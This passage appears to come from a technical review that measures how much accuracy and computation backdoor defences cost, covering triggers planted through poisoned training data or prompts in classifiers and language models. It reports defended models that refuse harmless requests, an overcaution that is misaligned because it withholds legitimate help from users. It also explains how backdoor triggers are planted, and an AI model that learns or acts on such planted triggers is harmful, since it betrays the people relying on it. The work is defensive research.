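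Feldman's result puts a lower bound on what a learner loses by not doing so:

$$\text{extra error}\;\ge\;\tau_1\times n_1$$

Here n₁ is the number of one-off training examples that the trained model gets wrong, and τ₁ is the expected share of future inputs that belong to a given kind seen once in training. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 traffic-sign photographs are one-offs, each of a different kind, and each kind makes up one in 50,000 of the signs on the road. A model that learns none of them loses 2,000/50,000, or 4 percentage points, of accuracy. If the data have almost no rare kinds, as is plausible for handwritten digits, the loss is much smaller.

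Du and colleagues cite another group's finding that differentially private models lose much more accuracy on underrepresented classes and subgroups, and say their own method exploits the same effect.

### Stopping before the model learns the trigger

A defender can also limit how much the model learns. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-base on poisoned text-classification data. In the first stage of training, the model learned the patterns that most examples share, and it learned the trigger only later. If training stays within the first stage, which they call moderate fitting, the model should do the main task and ignore the trigger.

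Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on the reverse order, in which the model learns poisoned examples fastest. Zhu and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference by giving the model a head start on the legitimate task. They found some support for this in an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 at a low learning rate, which mostly learned the legitimate task in the first few epochs and a patch trigger later. However, limiting the training did not stop a trigger they blended into the whole image. A defender who fine-tunes a model can't safely assume either order.

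Zhu and colleagues tried fewer epochs, a lower learning rate and a tighter limit on the trainable correction to the model. Ordinary LoRA wasn't enough, even though it trains so few numbers. They therefore generated all of the trainable numbers V in a LoRA-style method from a short trained vector E, through a narrow middle layer:

$$V=\text{Proj}_2\big(\sigma(\text{Proj}_1(E))\big)$$

Here σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the middle layer, or bottleneck, can be as narrow as a single number.

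Narrowing the bottleneck probably doesn't reduce capacity in the strict sense. The outer layer, Proj₂, has its own trainable number for every entry of V, so even a bottleneck of width one can produce almost any correction. But with a narrow bottleneck, fewer terms contribute to each entry, so V changes more slowly. The bottleneck may work mainly as another way to lower the learning rate.

The method worked well against a trigger made of meaningless words. On SST-2, a data set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 in one version cut the attack success rate from 97.2% to 8.1% and clean accuracy from 94.5% to 93.7%. Other triggers were harder to stop. When the attacker rewrote whole sentences into an unusual grammatical form, the attack success rate with a bottleneck of 1 was still 42% with 10% of the data poisoned, and 66% with 20%. When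 the trigger was an inserted sentence, cutting training from 15 epochs to one reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 35% and clean accuracy by 3.9 points.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how the same limits affect a small legitimate task. They applied the limits to an unpoisoned mix of 6,920 film-review sentences and 464 news stories to be sorted by topic.

| Setting | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on news topics |
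| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottleneck of 32 | 94.56% | 95.42% |
| Bottleneck of 6 | 93.47% | 89.82% |
| Bottleneck of 1 | 92.20% | 71.21% |
| Full fine-tuning, 10 epochs | 94.95% | 92.79% |
| Full fine-tuning, 1 epoch | 93.68% | 83.92% |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 94.23% | 93.05% |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.93% | 69.13% |

They present this as evidence that models learn majority patterns first. It is also the clearest measurement of how much the defence reduces accuracy on legitimate data. The tightest bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on the film-review task and 24.2 points on the news task. An evaluator who tested only on film reviews would report a loss of 2.4 points. If future inputs came in the same proportions as the training data, the average loss would be 3.7 points, but someone who needed the news task would consider the model broken.

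### Does strong augmentation avoid the trade-off?

Borgnia and colleagues also tested several forms of data augmentation stronger than the usual flips and crops. Mixup averages two training images and their labels. Cutout blacks out part of an image. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_i+(1-M)\odot x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

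M is a mask that equals 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere, and λ is the share of the original image that remains. For example, if a 16-by-16-pixel piece of a truck image covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image of a deer, λ is 0.75 and the label becomes three-quarters deer and one-quarter truck. The rectangle can cut up or cover a trigger, which weakens the trigger's link to the attacker's label.

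In the backdoor test, Borgnia and colleagues put a small patch on either all or a tenth of the images in one CIFAR-10 class and left the labels unchanged.

| Training | Attack success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy | Attack success, a tenth patched | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No strong augmentation | 100% | 85% | 57% | 94% |
| Mixup | 100% | 85% | 42% | 95% |
| CutMix | 36% | 94% | 23% | 95% |

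Most of CutMix's 9-point gain, from 85% to 94%, is probably accuracy that the attack had removed. When every training image of a class carries the patch, a model can learn to recognise that class by the patch alone and then fail on ordinary images of it. With ten equal classes, failing completely on one lowers accuracy by ten points, which is close to the gain. When only a tenth of the class carried the patch, CutMix gained one point. It also left the attack working on 23% of triggered images, which is too many for most uses.

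The paper's title says there is no accuracy trade-off. Its tests against Witches' Brew, averaged over 20 runs, don't fully support that:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Attack success, adaptive attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flips and crops only | 92.08% | 90% | 90% |
| Mixup of two images | 91.50% | 45% | 72% |
| CutMix | 91.62% | 75% | 60% |
| Cutout | 91.64% | 60% | 81% |
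| Mixup of four images | 87.45% | 5% | 55% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 86.05% | 5% | 20% |

MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Mild augmentations reduced accuracy by around half a point, but the attack still worked in about half the runs or more. The two augmentations that nearly stopped the basic attack reduced accuracy by 4.6 and 6.0 points. Borgnia and colleagues say that mixing four images alters the data so starkly that accuracy suffers. Mild augmentation is worth using anyway, but the versions strong enough to defend against this attack lose several points of accuracy. They still lost less than DP-SGD did at 0.05.

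Augmentation reduces accuracy when the original label no longer fits the altered image. Mirroring a "turn left" sign, for example, turns it into a "turn right" sign. A black rectangle over the digits of a speed limit sign hides the only difference between 30 and 80, but the model is still trained to predict one of them. With CutMix, the rectangle taken from a photograph of a ship may contain only sky, which makes the mixed label partly wrong. These changes do less harm to CIFAR-10 classes such as "truck" and "deer" than to classes that depend on a small detail, which is also what a patch trigger looks like.

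### Confining the backdoor to a part that can be replaced

Trap and Replace lets the backdoor into the model but tries to keep it in a part that the defender will throw away. Wang and colleagues divide the network into a large feature extractor, the stem, and a small classification head. During training they attach another head to the stem and train it to reconstruct the original image:

$$\min_{\theta_s,\theta_c,\theta_r}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\big[\mathcal L_{\text{clf}}(x)+\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}(x)\big]$$

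The model has three sets of weights, one each for the stem, the classification head and the reconstruction head. The reconstruction head can't rebuild an image from the trigger alone, so the stem has to retain the features of the real object. The classification head has no such restriction and learns the link between trigger and label. The defender then discards both heads, freezes the stem and trains a new classification head on clean images only. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used 2,500 clean images, or 5% of the training set.

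The defence reduced the average attack success rate over ten attacks from about 98% to 4.8%, and clean accuracy from about 89% to 82.9%. On CIFAR-10 without poison, accuracy also fell by about six points, from 89.81% to 83.87%. Anti-Backdoor Learning reduced it to 72.72% in the same test. Because the defence's losses are similar with and without poison, a defender can estimate the loss in accuracy beforehand on a clean data set.

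Wang and colleagues also applied each half of the method separately, which helps to locate the loss. The table gives clean accuracy under four attacks:

| Attack | No defence | Reconstruction only | New head only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ₂-Invisible | 89.28% | 89.06% | 85.08% | 83.72% |
| Trojan-WM | 89.48% | 88.50% | 84.26% | 80.01% |
| SIG | 89.27% | 81.10% | 84.03% | 82.99% |
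| LCBA | 86.35% | 81.22% | 84.31% | 82.47% |

Under the ℓ₂-Invisible and Trojan-WM attacks, reconstruction alone lowered accuracy by a point or less, and most of the loss appeared only after Wang and colleagues replaced the head. Under SIG and LCBA, which leave the labels of poisoned images correct, reconstruction alone lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points. It isn't clear why reconstruction reduced accuracy more under these two attacks.

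The new head loses accuracy because it learns from 2,500 images instead of 50,000. Under the ℓ₂-Invisible attack, accuracy rose from 72.0% with 250 clean images to 83.3% with 1,250. The size of the head matters just as much. With a single-layer head, accuracy stayed at about 88%, but the backdoor remained in the stem and the attacks succeeded over 96% of the time. A five-layer head removed most of the backdoor, but accuracy fell to between 73% and 77% because so few images can't train five layers well. The default of three layers is a compromise, and the best choice for another network could be different.

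*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes a honeypot module that absorbs a backdoor while a language model is fine-tuned. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a decoy branch that learns easy shortcuts early in training. Compared with undefended models, the defended models' clean accuracy ranged from 2.4 points higher under the BadNets attack to 3.1 points lower under SIG. Both designs depend on the decoy learning the backdoor, which an attacker can try to prevent. In the second paper's test of an adaptive attack, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time in the main branch but only 55.6% in the decoy, so much of the backdoor had bypassed the decoy.

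### Planting a backdoor that the defender controls

*Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) describes a method, PDB, that uses a second backdoor to override the attacker's. The defender adds training examples that carry their own trigger, such as a blue border around the photograph, and labels them by a reversible rule, for instance moving each class one place along the list. After training, the defender adds the border to every incoming photograph and shifts the model's answer back by one place.

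If a stop sign carries the attacker's yellow square, adding the defender's border should make the model output the class after "stop", which the defence then shifts back to "stop". This works only if the border affects the output more strongly than the square does, so the defender makes the border prominent and trains the model heavily on it.

PDB can reduce accuracy on the main task because the model has to learn each class under two labels, one with the border and one without, which uses some of its capacity. The border can also cover part of the photograph. Once the model is deployed, every legitimate input triggers the defensive backdoor, so users get the model's accuracy on bordered photographs. If the model classifies 94% of plain photographs correctly but gives the right shifted label for only 92% of bordered ones, its users get 92% accuracy. A test on plain photographs would miss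 that loss, so an evaluator has to measure clean accuracy with the border in place.

### Is some loss unavoidable?

All of these defences lost accuracy in at least some tests or could be expected to, so the loss may be unavoidable. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) shows that, without information about the structure of the training data, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a feature that occurs there naturally.

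In the traffic-sign example, an attacker may have added the 500 photographs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit". But the same 50,000 photographs could be an honest data set from a country where the road authority uses a yellow square to mean that a temporary speed limit replaces the sign's usual meaning. A training procedure that uses only the photographs and labels must treat both cases alike. If it stops the attack by suppressing the yellow square, a model trained the same way for that country will misread every temporary speed limit. If these are 1% of the signs there, the model loses up to one percentage point of accuracy.

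No defence can therefore be both safe and free of loss on every possible data set, but a given defence may lose no accuracy on a given data set. For example, a defender who knows that no road authority uses yellow squares can suppress them without losing accuracy. Trusted clean data can also show how common the mark is in genuine photographs. If 1% of them carried it, a clean sample of 2,500 should contain about 25 examples.

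Khaddaj and colleagues also examine the often unstated assumptions behind existing defences. They instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and under that assumption they give a detection method with theoretical guarantees. Moderate fitting relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that the model learns the trigger late because it is a minor feature. A defence becomes less secure when its assumption about the poison is wrong, and less accurate when legitimate examples also fit that assumption, as the 464 news stories did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

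Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum approached the question through spare capacity in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021). A backdoor needs a model that can change its answers on unusual inputs without changing them on ordinary ones. Manoj and Blum call the amount of room for such changes memorisation capacity. A linear classifier is enough to show the idea:

$$s(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3$$

Suppose a feature x₃ is zero in every ordinary input. Its weight w₃ then has no effect on clean accuracy, and an attacker who supplies a few examples with x₃ = 1 can push w₃ to any value. Removing x₃ from the model makes this backdoor impossible without reducing clean accuracy. Spare capacity like this makes backdoors possible, but it is hard to identify. If x₃ is nonzero in 1% of legitimate inputs and decides their class, removing it lowers accuracy by up to one percentage point. General limits on learning,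 such as fewer epochs or noisy gradients, don't target only spare capacity, so they also weaken what the model needs for rare inputs.

According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Manoj and Blum showed that, under certain assumptions, filtering out backdoor examples and learning a model that generalises robustly are nearly equivalent problems. In that setting, a defence can't avoid the difficulty of telling poisoned data from clean data just by not flagging any examples.

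Neither theory predicts how many points a particular defence will lose. The loss depends on how much of the legitimate data resembles what the defence suppresses, and often on practical limits unrelated to the theorems. Trap and Replace, for example, loses less accuracy when it has more clean images, so a shortage of trusted data accounts for much of its six-point loss on CIFAR-10.

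## What does a language model lose when it is fine-tuned under a defence?

A language model's score on its fine-tuning task is a poor measure of its other abilities. A model fine-tuned under a defence may keep that score but answer fewer factual questions correctly, reason less well or follow instructions less reliably. It may also refuse harmless requests or warn users about triggers that aren't there.

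A low attack success rate can hide such damage, as it did in some tests of ABL. When a backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, researchers often count every refusal as a failed attack, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested a repair method, BEEAR, on a backdoored copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. BEEAR looks for a disturbance inside the model that makes it comply, then trains the model to refuse despite that disturbance. After the repair, the attack success rate fell from 83.8% to 8.1%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions graded by GPT-4o, fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. A model that refuses ordinary requests as well as harmful ones could produce these results.

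### Training with the defender's own prompt

Poison-to-Poison, or P2P, acts during the original fine-tuning. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *P2P*, adapted the idea behind PDB, which overrides the attacker's backdoor with one that the defender controls, so that it also works for models that write text. The defender takes 20–30% of the training examples, adds a fixed prompt δ to each, changes the labels, and trains the model on these examples together with the original data. For a task with n classes the new label is the old one plus n. If the model has to write an answer, the defender puts a fixed prefix p in front of the correct one:

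$$x'=\tau(x,\delta),\qquad y'=\begin{cases}y+n & \text{for classification}\\ [\,p;\,y\,] & \text{for generation}\end{cases}$$

In a film-review task with the labels 0 for negative and 1 for positive, a negative review with the defender's prompt gets the label 2. After deployment, the defender adds the prompt to every input and translates 2 back to "negative". The model has learned to choose one of the old labels when the attacker's trigger is present, but the defender's prompt steers it towards the new ones.

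Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models with LoRA on data that contained 2% poison, or 5% for one attack. These are the results for Qwen-3-8B, averaged over the four to six attacks they tried on each task:

| Task | Attack success without P2P | With P2P | Accuracy without P2P | With P2P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 98.9% | 7.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 98.8% | 11.8% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
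| News topics (AG's News) | 95.9% | 1.2% | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| Question topics (Yahoo! Answers) | 95.6% | 5.4% | 70.5% | 69.6% |
| Maths word problems (Ape210K) | 93.1% | 0.3% | 75.6% | 76.0% |

Accuracy moved by at most 1.4 points in either direction. The gains could come from the training examples or the prompt that P2P adds, rather than from the defence itself. Other models did slightly worse. DeepSeek-R1 lost accuracy on the maths problems under all five attacks, by 1.5 points on average, and a model that classifies memes lost between 1.1 and 1.7 points. Accuracy on film reviews fell below 95% when too small a share of the examples was modified.

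Most of these comparisons use a poisoned model as the baseline. Zhao and colleagues also ran P2P on film-review data without any poison, and accuracy stayed at around 97%. That suggests P2P does little harm to accuracy when the data is clean, but sorting film reviews into two classes is an easy task for a model with eight billion parameters.

These experiments test each model only on the task it had just learned, so they don't show whether it can still do anything else. This matters in practice because P2P's protection depends on the defender's prompt. A user who wants the film-review model to summarise an email could keep the prompt, but the model may then answer with a label. Removing the prompt also removes the protection, because the poisoned examples stayed in the training data and P2P does nothing to stop the attacker's trigger without the prompt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that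 the prompt restricts the model's use on tasks it hasn't been trained for.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

The dummy-backdoor method of Iwahana and colleagues also uses a backdoor that the defender controls, but the defender removes it before deployment. This is meant to remove the attacker's backdoor too, so that users don't have to add anything to their inputs.

This could work if different backdoors rely on the same machinery inside the model. To check, Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger t changes the activations h at layer ℓ, which are the numbers that the layer passes on, averaged over a set of prompts D:

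$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(g(x,t))-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

Adding a trigger to a prompt changes the model's activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely the changes from two triggers align, where 1 means that both push the activations in the same direction. For pairs of triggers that made the model comply with harmful requests, the similarity from the middle layers onward was 0.8 to 1.0 when both triggers were of the same kind. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 between a nonsense word and a style of writing.

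As a later repair, the method takes two short LoRA stages:

1. The defender trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a made-up word, each with a compliant answer, and on 200 harmful requests without the word, each with a refusal. This plants the dummy backdoor.
2. The defender trains the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the made-up word, each with a refusal. This removes it.

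The defender can also use the method during the original fine-tuning by mixing the first-stage examples into the training data, here 20,000 general instructions. The model then learns the attacker's backdoor and the dummy at the same time, and the second stage follows as before.

The table averages the results over three attacks. Their triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and an unusual sentence structure.

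| Model | When the defence acts | Attack success before | After | MT-Bench before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | During fine-tuning | 78.8% | 1.0% | 5.26 | 5.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | During fine-tuning | 80.1% | 2.0% | 5.01 | 5.54 |
| Mistral-7B | During fine-tuning | 72.1% | 0.7% | 4.51 | 4.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Later repair | 84.9% | 3.4% | 5.18 | 5.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Later repair | 82.5% | 1.7% | 5.14 | 5.21 |
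| Mistral-7B | Later repair | 73.1% | 0.3% | 4.60 | 4.08 |

The attacks almost stopped working, and the ratings rose in five of the six rows. But the first three rows compare the final model with one that already contained the dummy backdoor, so they don't measure any harm from planting it. The repair rows compare the final model with the one the defender received, and in those rows Mistral's rating fell by about 11%. Iwahana and colleagues report no substantial degradation in the ratings, which understates Mistral's loss.

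The results were less favourable on a maths test, where the attacker's backdoor made the model give wrong answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Removing the dummy changed accuracy on questions without a trigger from 69.5% to 72.0% for Llama, from 76.0% to 72.0% for Qwen and from 53.5% to 45.5% for Mistral. Each figure comes from one run on 200 questions, so the results are very noisy. For example, after the removal Qwen scored 72.0% on plain questions and 77.5% on questions with the attacker's trigger, although the trigger should no longer have made any difference. Mistral's loss of eight points, or 16 questions, may still be real. The jailbreak experiments showed no such loss, as Mistral's rating there rose slightly when the method acted during fine-tuning.

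LoRA may limit the damage. With LoRA, Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters improved in every test. When Iwahana and colleagues instead updated every weight of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the backdoor lowered its already poor ratings by 8% to 19%, but they tried this on only one small model.

Refusals of harmless questions are a bigger gap in this evidence. The second stage contains only refusals, and it made the models refuse more harmful requests even without a trigger. It may also make them refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. MT-Bench has few questions of that kind, so a defender who uses the dummy method would need to test for this problem separately. Fine-tuning alone can also cause it, as it did for the Llama model of Souly and colleagues.

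The defender must also guess correctly what the attacker's backdoor does. In one experiment, the defender's dummy backdoor made the model begin its answers with an insult, while the attacker's made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy left the attack success rate at 61.6% for Llama, 48.5% for Qwen and 83.8% for Mistral. It also lowered Qwen's helpfulness rating from 5.26 to 4.26.

### Teaching a model to look for triggers

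Critical-CoT is a later repair for models that use chain of thought (CoT), meaning they reason step by step before they answer. The attacks it addresses add a false step to the reasoning. For example, the model solves a maths problem correctly, then multiplies the result by 2.1 because the trigger appeared in the question. An attacker can plant this behaviour through fine-tuning data, or without changing the model's weights by putting worked examples with the false step in the prompt.

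Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, train a model to notice and ignore such tricks. They insert triggers from a list of about 50 into reasoning problems. A separate clean model, told to look for a trigger, writes answers that point it out and then solve the problem properly. The training data include these answers but not the instructions, so the defended model learns to look for triggers unprompted. Half of the training examples are ordinary problems with ordinary solutions.

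Training has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the example answers. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which gives the model two answers to each question and trains it to favour one of them:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta^{+}-\Delta^{-})\big)\Big],\qquad \Delta^{\pm}=\log\pi_\theta(y^{\pm}|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{\pm}|x)$$

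Here π_θ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability it gave before this stage. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer y⁺ relative to the rejected answer y⁻. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. For a question with a trigger, the preferred answer points out the trigger and the rejected one contains the false step. For a clean question, the preferred answer is an ordinary solution and the rejected one wrongly calls the question suspicious.

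Truong and Le ran the stages separately and together. The figures match their results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, on GSM8K with poisoned examples in the prompt.

| Training | Clean accuracy | False alarms on clean questions | False steps detected | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 76.5% | 13.4% | 92.6% | 87.9% |
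| Preference optimisation only | 92.0% | 0.3% | 24.3% | 91.7% |
| Both | 91.7% | 1.0% | 98.9% | 92.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered clean accuracy by 17.4 points, which Truong and Le attribute to excessive caution. False alarms can explain at most 13.4 of those points, even if every one turned a right answer into a wrong one, so at least 4 points came from questions that the model didn't flag. Truong and Le also argue that false alarms do little harm, because ignoring a phrase such as "In your opinion" doesn't change the answer to a sum. If they are right, most of the 17.4 points must have another cause. But a false alarm can do harm when the phrase matters. For example, ignoring "each" in "two toys each from his mom and dad" changes the total.

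The model probably hadn't lost the ability to do the maths. It answered 87.9% of questions correctly when they contained a trigger, 11 points more than when they didn't. The second stage, with a learning rate one-tenth as high, brought clean accuracy back up to 91.7% in a single pass through the data, which is very little training for relearning arithmetic. It seems more likely that the first stage gave the model a habit of looking for something wrong, which helped on questions with a trigger and led to mistakes on those without one. The second stage corrects this habit directly because the answers it trains the model to avoid include false alarms, whereas supervised fine-tuning only provides good answers to copy.

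With preference optimisation alone, the model reported less than a quarter of the false steps but still answered 91.7% of the attacked questions correctly. It could do this because the training rewards leaving out the false step, whether or not the model reports it. Adding supervised fine-tuning as a first stage raised accuracy under attack by only half a point and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points, which is about four questions if the test used all 1,319 in GSM8K. So the first stage mainly improves the model's ability to report an attack. Truong and Le recommend both stages, but on these figures a defender who only needs correct answers could skip the first. The defender would want to confirm this beforehand on more than one model, and with backdoors that fine-tuning has planted in the weights.

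With both stages, clean accuracy fell by 2.2 points for GPT-OSS-20B, by 1.2 points for LLaMA-2-13B (from 43.4% to 42.2%) and by 0.7 points for Qwen3-14B (from 97.5% to 96.8%). The attack in these tests was in the prompt and the models themselves were not poisoned, so these are losses in accuracy for clean models.

The tests cover only maths and common-sense questions, not general knowledge, conversation or refusals. They do include some evidence about abilities outside the training task. When Truong and Le trained the two stronger models on common-sense questions and tested them on maths under attack, accuracy was 88.5% and 87.5%, roughly 3 to 8 points lower than after training on maths. A defence like this may therefore need examples from every kind of task the user cares about.

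### Smoothing the changes between layers

Internal consistency regularisation, or CROW, is another later repair. Min, Pham and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025, observed that a language model's internal state changes fairly steadily from one layer to the next on clean inputs and fluctuates more on triggered ones. CROW therefore fine-tunes the model to make neighbouring layers more alike. If h_k(x) is the output of layer k on input x, and the model has K layers, the average disagreement is

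$$R(x)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_k(x),h_{k+1}(x)\big)\Big)$$

The defender doesn't know the trigger. As a substitute, the program makes a small change δ to the numbers that represent the input, in the direction that increases the disagreement. In outline, the loss that CROW minimises is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CROW}}=\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}(x)+\alpha\,R(x+\delta)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, and α sets the weight of the consistency term.

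The formula suggests why CROW might reduce a model's abilities. R reaches zero only if no layer changes the direction of its input, and a model like that couldn't do much, because recalling a fact or working through a sum requires layers to change the internal state. The first term counteracts the consistency term, but only for abilities that the training examples exercise.

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the loss with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They used five attacks to make Llama-2-7B-chat write negatively about a topic, then applied CROW. The CBA and EmbedX attacks are triggered by particular words, and the other three by the topic itself. A second model scored the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13 for negativity and 46% on MMLU. The table gives averages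 over three topics and four poisoning rates.

| Attack | Negativity before CROW | After | MMLU before CROW | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBA | 0.21 | 0.15 | 44% | 40% |
| EmbedX | 0.22 | 0.19 | 43% | 38% |
| VPI (answers written by GPT-4) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 46% | 40% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers | 0.21 | 0.12 | 43% | 32% |
| Preference optimisation on the model's own answers | 0.29 | 0.16 | 36% | 29% |

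MMLU offers four choices per question, so guessing scores about 25%. CROW lowered the score of every group of models by at least four points. For VPI, the score fell six points and the bias became slightly stronger. Measured from the backdoored model, the supervised fine-tuning group lost the most, at 11 points. Das and colleagues instead measure from the original model's 46%, which gives the preference optimisation group the largest loss, at 17 points, but ten of those points were lost to the attack before CROW ran.

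Das and colleagues suggest that the losses are larger when a model learns the backdoor and useful abilities together. Suppose fine-tuning raises one weight from 0 to 1, making the model both more hostile towards a company and better at exam questions. A repair that returns the weight to 0 removes both effects. If two separate weights were responsible, the repair could reset only the one that causes the hostility. In the last two attacks, the model trained on answers it had mostly produced itself, which may have strengthened its existing abilities along with the bias.

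Das and colleagues' evidence for this is indirect. When they defended the same models with CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words with those of a clean reference model, some scored 47% or 48% on MMLU. The reference model scores 46%, so they infer that fine-tuning had made the models better at the questions. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that the models with supervised fine-tuning scored 43% without a defence, and they say the explanation needs further study. A more direct test would apply CROW to a clean model fine-tuned on the same questions with unbiased answers. If that model also lost 11 points, the backdoor would not be the cause. All of these results come from the Llama-2 family, which dates from 2023.

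CROW looks almost harmless in Iwahana and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the MT-Bench rating changed by at most 0.15 points under any of three attacks. However, CROW also did little to the backdoor, as the attack success rate stayed between 76% and 91%. Iwahana and colleagues used its default settings, with α = 10, and a defence whose settings are too weak for the model will usually appear to do little harm. MT-Bench also measures something different from MMLU, since a model can still write fluent, helpful-sounding answers after losing knowledge of law or chemistry.

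### Losses that further training causes by itself

Some of the losses in these experiments may come from additional training itself rather than from backdoors or defences. Souly and colleagues' Llama model lost much of its benchmark performance after fine-tuning on clean data alone. Bouger and colleagues (2026) attribute a drop in capability to continued pretraining, the further training of an existing model on general text. Repairs such as CROW and the dummy-backdoor method also train a finished model further, so they may reduce capability in the same way, whatever loss function they use.

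The measured loss can depend heavily on whether the defended model is compared with the original model or the backdoored one. When Truong and Le planted a backdoor in GPT-OSS-20B through fine-tuning, its clean accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.9% to 74.4%. Their defence, Critical-CoT, lowered it further to 72.8%. The defended model is therefore 21.1 points worse than the original, but the defence accounts for only 1.6 of those points. Qwen3-14B fell from 97.5% to 89.6% with the backdoor and recovered to 92.2% under the defence, probably because the defence's training data include clean maths problems.

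Truong and Le attribute the earlier drop to the attack, but they didn't fine-tune a copy of the model in the same way without the poison, so they can't tell how much of the drop came from the poison and how much from the fine-tuning. Another of their results suggests that fine-tuning on reasoning problems needn't be harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data raised the accuracy of the unpoisoned GPT-OSS-20B from 93.9% to 96.5%. With Critical-CoT instead, its accuracy was 91.7%, which is 2.2 points below the untouched model and 4.8 points below the model fine-tuned on clean data. The second comparison is more relevant to a company that was going to fine-tune its model anyway.

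For the dummy-backdoor method, a fair control would be a model trained in two LoRA stages of the same length on ordinary examples. CROW's control is simpler, because setting α to zero removes the consistency term while keeping the code and fine-tuning examples the same. The difference in MMLU between the models fine-tuned with and without the term is the loss that the term causes.

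## How much computation does a defence add?

Some defences barely increase the computation needed for training, while others multiply it several times. A defender can roughly estimate the increase beforehand by counting how many times each training example must pass through the model.

### Counting operations

A common approximation is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The forward pass, which computes the model's prediction, takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes four, because at each layer it calculates how the loss depends on the layer's inputs and how it depends on the layer's weights, and each calculation takes about as much work as the forward pass. Training a model with P parameters on T tokens therefore takes about 6PT operations.

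Suppose a company fine-tunes every weight of an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 examples of 500 tokens, for three epochs. That makes 30 million tokens and about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations. On hardware that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run takes an hour. With a defence, the relative cost is

$$\text{relative cost}=\frac{R\left[\sum_j P_jT_j\,(2F_j+4B_j)+E\right]}{6PT}$$

The sum covers every training stage and every helper model. Stage j has P_j parameters and T_j tokens, and each token goes through F_j forward and B_j backward passes. E is the work done outside the model, such as comparing examples with one another, and R is the number of complete runs the defender needs to find good settings. A compute ratio of 1.33 means an overhead of 33%.

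| What the defence adds | Relative cost | Time for the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.00 | 60 minutes |
| A helper model a tenth of the size, trained on the same data | 1.10 | 66 minutes |
| One extra forward pass per example | 1.33 | 80 minutes |
| A second version of each example, with its own backward pass | 2.00 | 120 minutes |
| Six complete runs to choose a setting | 6.00 | 360 minutes |

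P2P adds modified copies of 20–30% of the training examples, so it should take about 1.2 to 1.3 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. The dummy-backdoor method adds 600 short examples to 20,000, so the model processes 3% more examples if it sees each one equally often. Mixup and CutMix change the images but not the number of passes, so they add almost no computation. MaxUp needs a forward pass for every altered copy but a backward pass only for the worst one, so with four copies it takes 12 operations instead of six, which doubles the computation.

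The preference optimisation in Critical-CoT uses the probability the earlier model gave to each answer, which takes an extra forward pass through a frozen copy of that model. Since the copy never changes, the program can run it once on each answer and store the results. Over three epochs, this cuts the overhead from 33% to 11%.

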